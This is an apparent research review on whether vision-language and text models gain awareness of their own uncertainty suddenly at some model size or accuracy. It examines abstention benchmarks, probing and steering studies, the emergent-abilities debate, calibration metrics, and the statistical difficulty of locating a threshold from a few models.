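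Robot planners respond to prompts just as strongly. On a sample of 1,000 instructions, Yeke and colleagues raised GPT-5.4 Mini's abstention rate from 15.4% to 88.3% by adding an explicit policy on when to abstain. The same policy raised the rate of Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a Google model for robots, from 18.2% to 90.8%. The sample contained no valid instructions, so these rates don't show how much of the increase was indiscriminate refusal.

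Reasoning effort also affects how often a model of a given size declines. GPT-5.4 Mini declined 14.2% of all instructions with reasoning switched off, 14.8% at low effort, 11.6% at medium and 9.8% at high. Yeke and colleagues suggest that more reasoning helps a model build a plausible plan for an instruction it should question.

Training can also produce a large rise without teaching the model to use the image. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B on examples from their benchmark, recall rose from 26.9% to 83.3%, with a precision of 89.1%. But recall was also 83.3% when they randomised the images, and a simple classifier given only the question text reached 85.1%. The trained models had learned to judge from the wording whether a question was unanswerable. They gave the same reply to "What shape is the mirror?" in a room with one mirror and in a room with several.

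### Fog, water and the wording of the option

*How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, the visibility experiment from the third section, varies how difficult the images are and how the prompt words the option to abstain. It uses 1,000 photographs, each with a red box around one object, and asks what the object is. A depth model estimates how far away everything is. Simulated fog lets through a share e^(−3.912z/V) of the light from an object z metres away and replaces the rest with grey. V is the visibility, the distance at which a black object keeps only 2% of its contrast. The experiment lowers V from 250 metres to 1.95 in eight steps. A second version imitates clear water, which absorbs red light faster than blue.

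Besides the four possible answers, the models had an option to abstain, which either named the reason ("I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide") or was simply "I don't know". These are the results at a visibility of 7.8 metres, with accuracy measured when there was no option to abstain:

| Model | Fog: accuracy | Fog: abstains, reason named | Fog: abstains, "I don't know" | Water: accuracy | Water: abstains, reason named | Water: abstains, "I don't know" |
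|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 38% | 85% | 53% | 27% | 70% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 41% | 95% | 88% | 29% | 100% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5 2B | 31% | 97% | 85% | 24% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 36% | 92% | 91% | 29% | 100% | 100% |

Someone who tested only Qwen3-VL with "I don't know" in water might conclude that awareness appears between 2 and 4 billion parameters, because abstention rises from 30% to 98%. Accuracy is almost the same at the two sizes, so it can't explain the rise. Size isn't a good explanation either, since InternVL3.5 2B abstains on 99% of the questions. In fog, naming the reason reduces the gap between the two Qwen models from 35 points to 10. (The 4B model saw only 400 of the photographs, but sampling error on that scale is far too small to account for the gap in water.)

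The smaller Qwen model didn't reliably choose "I don't know" even when the image was plain grey. It chose that option 45% of the time, compared with 85% for the option that named the reason.

Changing the form of the question had a larger effect than either wording. The models also answered yes/no questions about the same boxed objects, such as whether the object was a bus. At 7.8 metres in fog, none of the four models abstained on more than 10% of these questions, even when the abstain option named the reason. In the thickest fog, they answered "No" to nearly everything. The study concludes that an abstain option is "a cue, not a capability".

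On the original questions, abstention tracked the loss of accuracy well when the option to abstain named the reason. As visibility decreased, Qwen3-VL 2B's accuracy fell halfway from its clear-image value to chance at about 12 metres. Its abstention rate reached its halfway point at about 14 metres with the option that named the reason, but not until about 8 metres with "I don't know". Its average token probability never fell halfway, and was still 0.81 at 1.95 metres, where the model was right 25% of the time, no better than chance.

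If good abstention required a certain level of accuracy, we would expect these small models to lose the ability as the fog thickened.

### Photographs on which a prompt nearly suffices

Larger models do better in a simpler test. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, asked models to sort 3,000 photographs into ten everyday categories and reject any that didn't fit. Of the 1,200 that didn't fit, Qwen2.5-VL rejected 78% at 3B parameters, 97% at 7B and 99% at 72B. At least 97% of each model's rejections were correct.

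Most of the improvement comes between the two smaller sizes, which leaves little room for further gains. Newer training had a similar effect without a change in size, since the previous Qwen generation's 7B model rejected only 76%.

Wang and Nalisnick also added noise and blur to photographs. Accuracy fell as the noise and blur increased, but when the prompt told the models to return "unknown" for ambiguous images, the answers they still gave were much more accurate. Some of the larger models rejected very noisy images even without that instruction. On ordinary photographs, a prompt can nearly solve the problem of models answering when they should decline.

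Larger models lost their advantage on specialised images. The models had to classify heart traces as normal or abnormal and reject drawings of random lines. All three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL rejected at least 97% of the random lines. But their precision implies that the 72B model also rejected about 76% of the genuine traces, compared with 34% for the 3B model and 5% for the 7B model.

Letting the models abstain hardly helped with photographs of galaxies whose shape human volunteers had disagreed about. Accuracy fell as the volunteers' disagreement increased, but the models didn't avoid these errors by abstaining. Wang and Nalisnick looked for hidden uncertainty by having the models describe each image several times. The descriptions varied more for noisy photographs than for clear ones, but no more for ambiguous galaxies than for obvious ones. This suggests that the models had little awareness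 of the ambiguity and that a better prompt would have helped little.

### Do models know more than they express?

Pramono and colleagues argue that on their physics videos, the models detect missing evidence but don't report it. Their benchmark, TRAPSBench (described in the first section), pairs each answerable item with an unanswerable one, for example by hiding the outcome behind a wall or ending the video too early. A model that always or never abstains scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. When the prompt didn't mention abstention, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of the 16 models, at 0.292. It abstained on 49% of the unanswerable items and 1.5% of the answerable ones.

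We can compare models by size in two families. The table shows the score and, in brackets, the difference between abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable items.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that allows "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.142 (27 points) | 0.155 (30 points) |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 0.246 (37 points) | 0.441 (63 points) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.018 (3 points) | 0.224 (33 points) |
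| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 0.057 (9 points) | 0.388 (55 points) |

The larger model does better in both families, and the gap is much wider with the second prompt. In Qwen3-VL, it grows from 10 points to 33. Some of this may be because the 8B model saw 16 frames of each video, while the 235B model saw up to 25. A small model can also do better than a large one from another family. Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, had a difference of 40 points with the ordinary prompt, more than Qwen3-VL 235B.

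Pramono and colleagues base their argument partly on this effect of the prompt. If models correctly abstain on many items just because the prompt lets them say "I don't know", they must already have been able to recognise those items as unanswerable.

They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a particular property from a model's internal activity. They recorded the activity of Qwen3-VL 8B at every layer, trained a probe to separate answerable from unanswerable items in one group of pairs, and tested it on another. A probe trained on videos with walls reached an AUROC of 0.91 on questions with false premises about other scenes. The average over all twelve combinations of groups was 0.79. The results were similar when the only unanswerable items they kept were those the model had answered, so the information was present even when the model failed to abstain.

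Finally, they tried to control abstention directly. They calculated the average difference between the model's activity on unanswerable and answerable items, then added a multiple of that difference at one layer while the model processed new items. With the "I don't know" prompt, this raised abstention on answerable items from 11% to 54%. Subtracting it reduced abstention on unanswerable items from 67% to 32%. Abstention changed in the same directions in Gemma 4 E4B and LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B. Pramono and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is expression rather than perception, and that removing it will probably require changing how models produce their output rather than making them larger.

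#### Testing the argument

A probe that finds information in a model doesn't show that the model uses it. A classifier could predict the time of day from a photograph's pixels, but the camera doesn't use that information.

A probe may also pick up something other than missing evidence. Within a single group of pairs, probes separated the two kinds of item perfectly from the first layer onwards, because a video with a wall looks different from one without. Pramono and colleagues therefore rely on testing whether a probe trained on one group works on another, including groups that use identical videos and change only the question. This is a much better test, but they use the test labels to choose the best of 37 layers for each combination, which makes the reported figures somewhat too high. Even so, the weakest combination reached only 0.57. The internal differences for hidden outcomes and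 for videos that end too early were also almost unrelated, so the model doesn't seem to have one general signal for missing evidence.

The experiments that changed the model's activity come closer to showing that it uses the information. They show that adding this pattern can cause abstention, but not that models normally fail to abstain because something blocks it. Pramono and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern might partly encode a general tendency to hedge. A more direct test, which they leave for future work, would swap activity between matched videos to see what causes natural abstentions.

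With the ordinary prompt, adding the pattern raised Qwen3-VL 8B's abstention on answerable items only from 0% to 1%. Pramono and colleagues think this prompt blocks the signal from reaching the output, but abstention under it may depend on something else. The block was only partial in Gemma and absent in LLaVA, so it can't be the general reason models fail to abstain.

The model's written reasoning offers more direct evidence of a gap. In a sample of about 100 unanswerable items that the "Thinking" version of Qwen3-VL 235B had answered, the model expressed doubt in its reasoning 24% of the time but still gave a definite answer. However, in at least 87% of the failures sampled from each of six models, the reply described things that the video didn't show, which is hard to explain as only a failure to express doubt.

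The prompt also had the least effect on the three small models that the researchers probed. Allowing models to say "I don't know" widened the difference in abstention rates by 50 points in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by only 3 to 11 points in Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B. The behavioural evidence that models mainly fail to express uncertainty, rather than to detect it, is therefore strongest for large commercial models whose internal activity outsiders can't record. Probes find a signal in the three small models, but the prompt does little to bring it out in their answers.

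If small models already have this signal, a jump in abstention at some larger size could reflect a change in how models act on it, not in their awareness. Checking this would require probing several sizes of one model family. Pramono and colleagues probed three models of similar size from different families.

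## Have sudden changes with scale held up in other abilities and in text-only models?

Some sudden changes have held up, but the best-supported ones don't happen at a fixed model size. The closest precedents for a critical level are based on only a few model sizes per family. In text-only models, studies of uncertainty have found gradual gains, early gains that level off, and no gains.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

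*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) reported that performance on some tasks stayed flat as language models grew, then improved sharply beyond a certain scale. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argued that many of these jumps result from all-or-nothing metrics, which give no credit for nearly correct answers.

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and an answer counts as correct only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

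| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

The middle column rises steadily throughout, but someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the model acquires a new ability when it gets about 80% of steps right.

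Some of the evidence on abstention, such as Miyai and colleagues' tests, has the same weakness, because a model passes only if it succeeds with every order of the options. The bend in penalty scores has a different cause, described in the second section. AUROC avoids the problem because it reflects small improvements, but a more gradual metric doesn't remove every jump.

### Opposite trends that cancel

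Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 text-only models on multiple-choice tasks where accuracy was known to jump. They replaced accuracy with a continuous score, −(1 − p)², where p is the probability a model assigns to the correct option after the options' probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. On a set of questions in Persian, the jump became a smooth rise. On arithmetic and on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the continuous score still rose sharply.

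To find out why, they sorted MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty and plotted performance on each group against the computing power used in training. As computing power increased, performance on the easiest questions improved, got worse and then improved again, while performance on the hardest got worse before it improved. The early trends roughly cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat until about the point where performance on the easy questions began to improve again.

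One of the hard questions is where heat does not flow from, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The smaller models gave the right option an average probability of 18%, the lowest of the four options, and gave 29% to the one that would be right without the word "not". Wu and Lo suggest that models first learn to solve an easier, misleading version of such questions, which lowers their scores until they are capable enough to answer the real one.

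The pattern also made the rise partly predictable. Wu and Lo fitted one curve to the easiest third of the questions and another to the hardest third, using only models below the threshold, and averaged the two. This predicted the rise better than a single S-shaped curve fitted to accuracy.

However, they chose the threshold by eye. They also sorted the questions by how well the models below the threshold did on them, then plotted the scores of those same models. If the smallest models give every option a similar probability, all ten groups start at about the same score, and the sorting itself will make them move apart. Some of the early divergence may come from the sorting.

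A flat stretch in a plot of uncertainty awareness could also come from opposite trends that cancel out. For example, between the two larger GPT-5.4 models that Yeke and colleagues tested, abstention rose on some kinds of instruction and fell on others. If one of these trends reversed at a larger size, the total could start to climb without any sudden change in the models.

### Jumps that depend on the random seed

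A random seed determines a model's starting parameters and the order in which it sees its training data. Developers usually train one model of each size, so their results can't show how much depends on the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many models of each size that differed only in their seed.

In one experiment, 200 small models of each size learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models did well, others failed, and few fell in between. As size increased, the share of models above 20% accuracy mostly grew gradually, but the most common result jumped from low accuracy to high. A plot with one model per size could therefore show either a steady rise or a sudden one, depending on the random seeds.

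Zhao and colleagues then checked whether the clusters came from all-or-nothing scoring by replacing it with the model's loss on the worst token of each answer. This loss rises continuously as the probability the model gives the correct token falls. The two clusters still appeared with this measure.

They found something similar in larger models. Training a large model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its last attention layer and output layer with 80 different seeds, and trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. The results depended on the share of MMLU questions in the mixture:

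- At 5%, most of the 80 models scored close to zero because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format.
- At 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another reached 25% or more, the level expected from guessing.
- Above 20%, all the models scored around 25% or higher.

With the 10% mixture, every copy of the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B scored around 25% or higher. The smaller model's two clusters also appeared in its loss on MMLU, where a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). The smaller model's loss on the training data had a smooth distribution with one peak, so the clusters weren't just ordinary variation between training runs.

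These results suggest that not every jump is a product of the metric. If all models of a given size had partly learned a skill, their scores on a continuous metric should form a single cluster that shifts gradually as size increases. Two clusters suggest that some models have learned the skill and others haven't. According to Zhao and colleagues, even Schaeffer and colleagues found that 8% of the datasets with the clearest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, kept those jumps.

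The results are also evidence against a fixed critical size. In the addition experiment, success first became possible at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, but it became the most common outcome only in larger models. Suppose a developer trains one model at each of three sizes, with chances of 20%, 50% and 80% of landing in the high cluster. A plot of the results has a 64% chance of showing a single upward jump, which is equally likely to come at either step. It has a 20% chance of showing some model doing worse than the next smaller one, and a 16% chance of showing all three in the same cluster. Two model families with identical chances at each size could therefore easily appear to have different critical sizes.

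A larger model can also fail completely where a smaller one partly succeeds. In an experiment on turning statements into questions, three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences that tested whether they had learned the correct grammatical rule. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

Zhao and colleagues didn't test uncertainty awareness, and resetting two layers is a rough substitute for retraining a large model. The Qwen2.5 models were also largely relearning an answer format. But choosing "None of the above" or replying "I don't know" also depends partly on learned answer formats, so abstention might vary between training runs in the same way.

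### Negated questions about images

The closest precedent among vision-language models is their handling of the word "not". *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to turn 7,379 questions about images into their opposites, such as "Who did not write this book?" Each question has two options, so a model that ignores the "not" will usually choose the wrong one. People got 89% of a sample right.

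The study tested 20 models from seven families and reports a U-shaped trend, in which performance falls and then rises as models get larger. The table shows four of the families. Its last column gives an estimate of how often each model takes the "not" into account.

| Model | Original questions right | Negated questions right | "Not" taken into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian 8B | 83.8% | 55.7% | 58% |
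| Cambrian 13B | 83.6% | 50.3% | 50% |
| Cambrian 34B | 87.4% | 59.9% | 63% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 73.3% | 47.9% | 45% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 74.3% | 40.3% | 30% |
| Molmo 1B | 80.7% | 32.2% | 21% |
| Molmo 7B-O | 81.3% | 38.6% | 32% |
| Molmo 72B | 87.5% | 74.5% | 83% |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 85.4% | 53.4% | 55% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 88.8% | 57.2% | 59% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 92.2% | 72.7% | 77% |

The estimate assumes that a model gets a share a of the original questions right and takes the "not" into account a share n of the time, regardless of whether it got the original question right. It gets a negated question right if it does both or neither, so its score is a × n + (1 − a)(1 − n). Greater accuracy on the original questions raises this score when n is above one half but lowers it when n is below one half, because a model that usually misses the "not" then picks the answer to the original question more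 reliably.

Zhang and colleagues explain the U-shape in much the same way, as a steady gain in accuracy combined with a late improvement in understanding negation. But this doesn't explain the falls in the table. Cambrian's accuracy on the original questions barely changed between 8B and 13B, while its score on negated questions fell by 5.4 points. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose by one point, which under this formula can lower the negated score by at most one point, but that score fell by 7.6 points. The larger models in these pairs were worse at handling negation.

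Size may not be the reason, because Cambrian's 13B model uses Vicuna, an older language model than the Llama 3 in the 8B version. The same is true of VILA, the other family that Zhang and colleagues give as an example. VILA's score on general questions rises from 40% to 57%, dips to 51% at 13B and then rises to 73%, which isn't a simple U. Four of the seven families only improve with size.

Qwen2-VL comes closest to an L-shaped curve. Each step up in size adds 3.4 points of accuracy on the original questions, but on negated questions the step to 7B adds 3.8 points and the step from 7B to 72B adds 15.5. Without a model between 7B and 72B, we can't tell whether the change was sudden. Molmo also improves greatly over that range, but its two 7B versions score 38.6% and 55.3% on negated questions, so much of the difference can come from something other than size.

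### A claimed crossing point for truthfulness

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) makes the claim closest to the hypothesis about uncertainty. It reports that models below a critical size, which varies by family, become less truthful as their reasoning improves, while in larger models the two improve together. The evidence comes from 63 text-only models in 16 families, tested before any training to follow instructions.

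Amin measures reasoning with HellaSwag and truthfulness with TruthfulQA. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. TruthfulQA uses questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. For each pair of neighbouring model sizes in a family, he divides the change in the TruthfulQA score by the change in the HellaSwag score. The crossing point is where this ratio changes from negative to positive.

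| Family | Number of models | Crossing point (billions of parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 8 | 0.12 |
| Cerebras | 6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-Neo | 4 | 1.3 |
| BLOOM | 6 | 1.7 |
| Pythia | 8 | 3.5 |
| Falcon | 3 | 7.0 |
| Phi | 4 | none |
| Qwen3 | 5 | none |

The crossing points differ by a factor of about 60, and some are based on very little data. Falcon's three models give only two ratios, so a change of sign can only appear around the middle model. GPT-Neo's four models give three ratios. The ratios are also sensitive to small changes, since TruthfulQA has 817 questions and changing eight answers can move a score by about one percentage point.

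Even for Pythia, which Amin calls the best-characterised family, the 95% confidence interval for the transition runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters. The upper end exceeds the size of the largest Pythia model, 12 billion. Elsewhere, the paper places the transition at the 1-billion-parameter model, well below that interval. The correlation between the two scores across all eight Pythia models is −0.989. A large recovery in truthfulness above 3.5 billion parameters would have weakened this correlation, so any recovery must have been slight.

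Amin cites OLMo as independent confirmation. Its HellaSwag score rose by 13.9 points between the 1B and 7B models, while its TruthfulQA score stayed at 31.1%. He interprets the resulting ratio of zero as a transition at 1 billion parameters. But two models give only one ratio for the whole interval between them. Within that interval, the TruthfulQA score might have fallen and recovered, or not changed at all.

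Phi and Qwen3 show no crossing. Amin attributes this to carefully selected training data, which he says can move the critical size below the smallest model tested. This explanation could be right, but it makes his claim hard to refute. He writes that a family of at least five models between 0.1 and 10 billion parameters with no change of sign would weaken the claim, and Qwen3 nearly fits that description. He also reports that the link between reasoning and truthfulness, by an internal measure, weakens again at 30 to 72 billion parameters, so even on his account the improvement above the crossing point isn't permanent.

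*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found no such fall in truthfulness. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose with each increase in size in every family tested, including Qwen2.5, which Amin lists among the families where the two abilities conflict at small sizes. The smallest Qwen2.5 model scored 22.4%, below the 26% expected from guessing, so misconceptions did lower its accuracy. The two studies may have used different versions of the models and the test.

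### Abstention and confidence in text-only models

TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids false answers, not whether it can tell which of its answers are false. Text-only studies that measure uncertainty more directly give little evidence that uncertainty awareness jumps at a critical model size.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that include questions a model should decline to answer, such as those with false premises, missing details or no known answer. In its tests, Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters declined almost the same share of these questions on average. Accuracy did not reliably predict how often models declined either, since more accurate models declined more often on mathematics problems with missing information but less often on questions about events too recent for them to know.

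An average over 20 datasets could hide opposite trends, as in Wu and Lo's results. It also leaves out needless abstentions, where the larger Qwen3-VL models improved most. Kirichenko and colleagues focused on the share of unanswerable questions declined because the models they tested rarely abstained needlessly. Training affected abstention more than size did. Models with extra training in reasoning declined 24% less often on average than the versions without it, and letting them reason at greater length generally made abstention worse.

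*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* reports more favourable results for large models. It covers 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters, tested on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Larger models generally had better calibration and higher AUROC, whether their confidence came from token probabilities or from a number they stated. But some very accurate models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 405B, had poor uncertainty estimates.

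The Qwen3 models show the effect of size most clearly because their training was similar. The 0.6B and 1.7B models often did little better than chance at identifying their errors. The 14B and 32B models did best, but the gains levelled off and the 8B model was already competitive. If there is a threshold here, it occurs among the smaller models and is followed by a plateau, whereas the hypothesis predicts a steep rise among the most accurate models.

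A third signal, another model's judgment of confidence from hedging words such as "probably", gave a misleading trend with size. Some smaller models had higher AUROCs than larger ones because they often ignored the instructions, and the judge treated those replies as uncertain. Many of those replies were also wrong, so low confidence scores coincided with errors even though the models hadn't expressed any doubt.

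Results also differ between families. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, report that larger models have lower uncertainty and suggest a scaling law, based on two sizes in each of two families. Lower uncertainty is an improvement only if the answers deserve it. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, these were the AUROCs when the models answered without writing out their reasoning:

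| Confidence signal | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Model judges its own answer | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Agreement among several answers | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Self-knowledge seemed to appear between 2 and 4 billion parameters in Qwen3, but in Llama 3.2, three of the four signals got slightly worse over a similar range. The calibration error for the probability of the whole answer also fell from 0.52 to 0.22 in Qwen3 but rose from 0.29 to 0.52 in Llama 3.2.

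### Why larger models look better calibrated

Several studies from 2026 nevertheless find that larger models tend to be better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The larger model did better in every generation the study compared. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the previous generation of Gemini models.

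The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as awareness. If a model always states its overall accuracy, *a*, as its confidence, it scores *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. Its score improves as accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, even though its confidence is always the same for right and wrong answers. Low accuracy alone can't explain Flash-Lite's result, since a model that always stated 50% confidence would score 0.25 at any accuracy.

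*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* found that, among the models it tested, larger ones were better calibrated because their accuracy was closer to their stated confidence, which hardly changed with size. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both sets of questions. If a model always states 90% confidence, its calibration error is 0.40 when it is 50% accurate and 0.10 when it is 80% accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases.

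The same model was also well calibrated on one set of questions and badly overconfident on another. The study corrected confidence with a "temperature", where 1 means no change and higher values reduce confidence more. Qwen2.5-7B needed a temperature of 0.97 on ARC, a set of school science questions, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. Good calibration on ARC, the easier test, therefore didn't show that the model had passed a general threshold.

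*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that earlier studies repeatedly found better calibration in larger models. In its own tests, the robustness of confidence estimates to changes in wording improved only mildly with model size, and often inconsistently across models and methods of measuring confidence.

The advantage of larger models can reverse when accuracy is held equal. In the comparison from *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* described in the first section, the Brier score worsened a lot over the first 4 billion additional parameters and less over the next 2 billion. Probes trained to estimate confidence did not get consistently worse with size, so the larger models' overconfidence may be correctable.

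## Can a threshold be located from a few model sizes?

Most model families in this field come in only three or four sizes, which is too few to locate a threshold. A smooth curve and a curve with a sharp bend can both pass exactly through four points, so the position of the bend depends on the type of curve the analyst chose to fit. Even a dozen models are too few if they come from a few families and cover a narrow range of accuracy.

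### Four numbers for four points

We can describe an L-shaped curve as two straight lines that meet at a corner. The score at accuracy a is c + b₁(a − k) below the corner and c + b₂(a − k) above it. This takes four numbers: the corner's position k, its height c and the slopes b₁ and b₂. Four models can therefore determine all four numbers, leaving no data to check the fit.

For example, four models could lie on the constant-discrimination curve from the second section, which has an AUROC of 0.76 and a penalty of 1. The curve is smooth, and all four models are equally good at recognising their own errors.

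| Forced accuracy | Score | Standard error with 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0470 | 0.013 |
| 40% | 0.1055 | 0.018 |
| 60% | 0.3055 | 0.024 |
| 70% | 0.4470 | 0.025 |

Between the two weaker models, the score rises by 0.0585 over 10 points of accuracy, a slope of 0.585. Between the two stronger ones, it rises by 0.1415, a slope of 1.415. If we extend both lines to 50% accuracy, the lower line reaches 0.1055 + 0.0585 = 0.164 and the upper line reaches 0.3055 − 0.1415 = 0.164. Because the lines meet at exactly 50% and pass through all four points, an analyst could report a perfect fit and a slope that more than doubles at a critical accuracy, even though no such change exists in the models.

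A cubic curve, which also has four adjustable numbers but no corner, also fits the same points perfectly. It predicts a score of 0.192 at 50% accuracy, and the true score is 0.191.

A fifth model at 50% accuracy could in principle settle the question, because the two lines predict 0.164 there, about 0.0275 too low. Such a model answers 34.6% of questions correctly and 15.4% incorrectly, and abstains on the rest. The variance of its score on a single question is therefore 0.346 + 0.154 − 0.191², or 0.463, and the standard deviation is 0.68. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is 0.68/√1,000, or 0.022, so the gap is only 1.3 standard errors, well within ordinary noise.

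*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the number of questions an evaluation needs. For this comparison, it reduces to n = (z × 0.68/0.0275)². If z is 1.96, the usual standard for significance, n is about 2,400, but a test of that size would miss the gap half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time requires a z of 2.8 and about 4,800 questions.

Even that figure is too low, because it assumes that the first four scores are exact and that the corner stays fixed. An analyst could keep the two lines by refitting them to all five models. Corners at 47% and 53% then tie for the best fit, and both fits are within 0.009 of every score. Ruling out every pair of lines would take about 36,000 questions per model if the models' scores were independent. Miller recommends comparing models question by question on the same test, which removes the noise they share. If different models'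 scores on the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the number would fall to about 18,000.

Detecting a gap between the two lines and the true score also takes more questions in the middle of the bend than at 20% accuracy. At 20%, the lines predict a score of −0.012, while the true score is 0.014. That gap is about as large as the one at 50%, but a model at 20% accuracy abstains on 94% of questions, so its score is much less noisy. If we again treat the first four scores as exact, about 750 questions would be enough to detect the gap 80% of the time, compared with 4,800 at 50% accuracy.

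#### How uncertain is the corner?

The position of the corner also depends on what the analyst assumes about the flat part. Fong, Huang and colleagues (2017) describe *chngpt*, a software package for fitting thresholds, and distinguish a "segmented" curve, whose first line may slope, from a "hinge", whose first line must be flat. The hinge is closer to the L-shaped hypothesis and has only three parameters. Fitted to the same four models, it puts the corner at 35% instead of 50%. It misses the scores by at most 0.018, which is too small to distinguish from noise with 1,000 questions.

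Even if we choose the segmented curve, we can't locate its corner precisely. With 1,000 independent questions per model, the corner's standard error is about 8 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 34% to 66% accuracy, which is wider than the gap between the two middle models.

### Twelve real models

Seifi and colleagues provide more data points, from twelve models with accuracies between 48% and 71%. In their results, coverage at 20% risk rises with accuracy, and we would expect it to curve upward even if discrimination stayed constant.

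The usual way to find a corner, described in *First-passage-based boundary estimation in functional data*, is to try many candidate positions, fit the best pair of lines for each, and keep the position with the smallest squared error. A single straight line through the twelve coverage figures leaves a total squared error of 0.0202. If we require at least three models on each side of the corner, counting any model at the corner itself, the best pair of lines meets at 54% accuracy, with an error of 0.0189. A corner at 66% gives an error of 0.0190. We therefore can't tell from these data whether a threshold lies at 54% or 66%, and neither fits much better than a single line.

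In *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold*, Hansen (2017) measures how much adding a kink improves on a straight-line fit by dividing the reduction in squared error by the remaining error and multiplying by the number of observations. Here the result is about 0.8. If the true relationship were a straight line, random noise in twelve independent models would produce an average of about 1.7 even with the kink's location fixed in advance, and more if the analyst searched for it.

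The AUROCs of the same models show the opposite pattern. The fitted line is flatter above the breakpoint than below it, wherever we place the breakpoint within that range.

The twelve models also provide less information than twelve independent models would. All three Qwen3-VL models have coverage 0.04 to 0.06 below the straight line, probably because they share much of their design and training. Leaving out one family could therefore change the fit more than leaving out three unrelated models.

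### Other ways to get a false corner

Comparing model sizes across families mixes the effect of size with the effects of training and everything else that developers changed. *EuraGovExam* (Kim, Gil and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 vision-language models on scanned civil service exams. Accuracy among the six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 7% to 32%, a spread of 25 points. Within the Qwen2-VL family, going from 2 to 72 billion parameters raised accuracy by only 19 points, from 26% to 45%.

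The lowest of these figures also show that accuracy can measure something other than knowledge. Random guessing would get about 24% on these exams, but Kim and colleagues marked an answer wrong if it was not in the required format. A model that fails to follow the format is plotted at a lower accuracy than its knowledge warrants, and it may also fail to follow an instruction about abstaining. If larger models follow both instructions, the plot can bend even though awareness has not changed.

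Even within a model family, results from one model per size are weak evidence for the shape of a curve, because Zhao and colleagues found both smooth and sudden trends among models that differed only in their random seed.

When accuracy and the score are measured on the same questions, a model that is lucky on those questions gets a higher value for both. This can produce a corner in a plot. Suppose a plot contains several models that are truly 30% accurate and several that are truly 70% accurate, all with an AUROC of 0.76. With 200 questions each, the measured accuracies within a group would typically vary by about 3 percentage points either way.

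When luck turns a wrong answer into a right one, the model gains a point if it would release the right answer, and avoids losing a point if it would have released the wrong one. The average gain is the sum of the two release rates, which is 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45 at 30% accuracy and 0.91 + 0.64 = 1.55 at 70%. The weaker group therefore spreads along a shallow line and the stronger group along a steep one, and the two lines meet at 50% accuracy. The plot would show an L with many points on each arm, even though the models had only two levels of ability.

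An evaluator can avoid this by measuring accuracy on one random half of the questions and the score on the other half. Luck on one half is then independent of luck on the other. But errors in measured accuracy also blur a real corner in the curve, so both halves need to be large.

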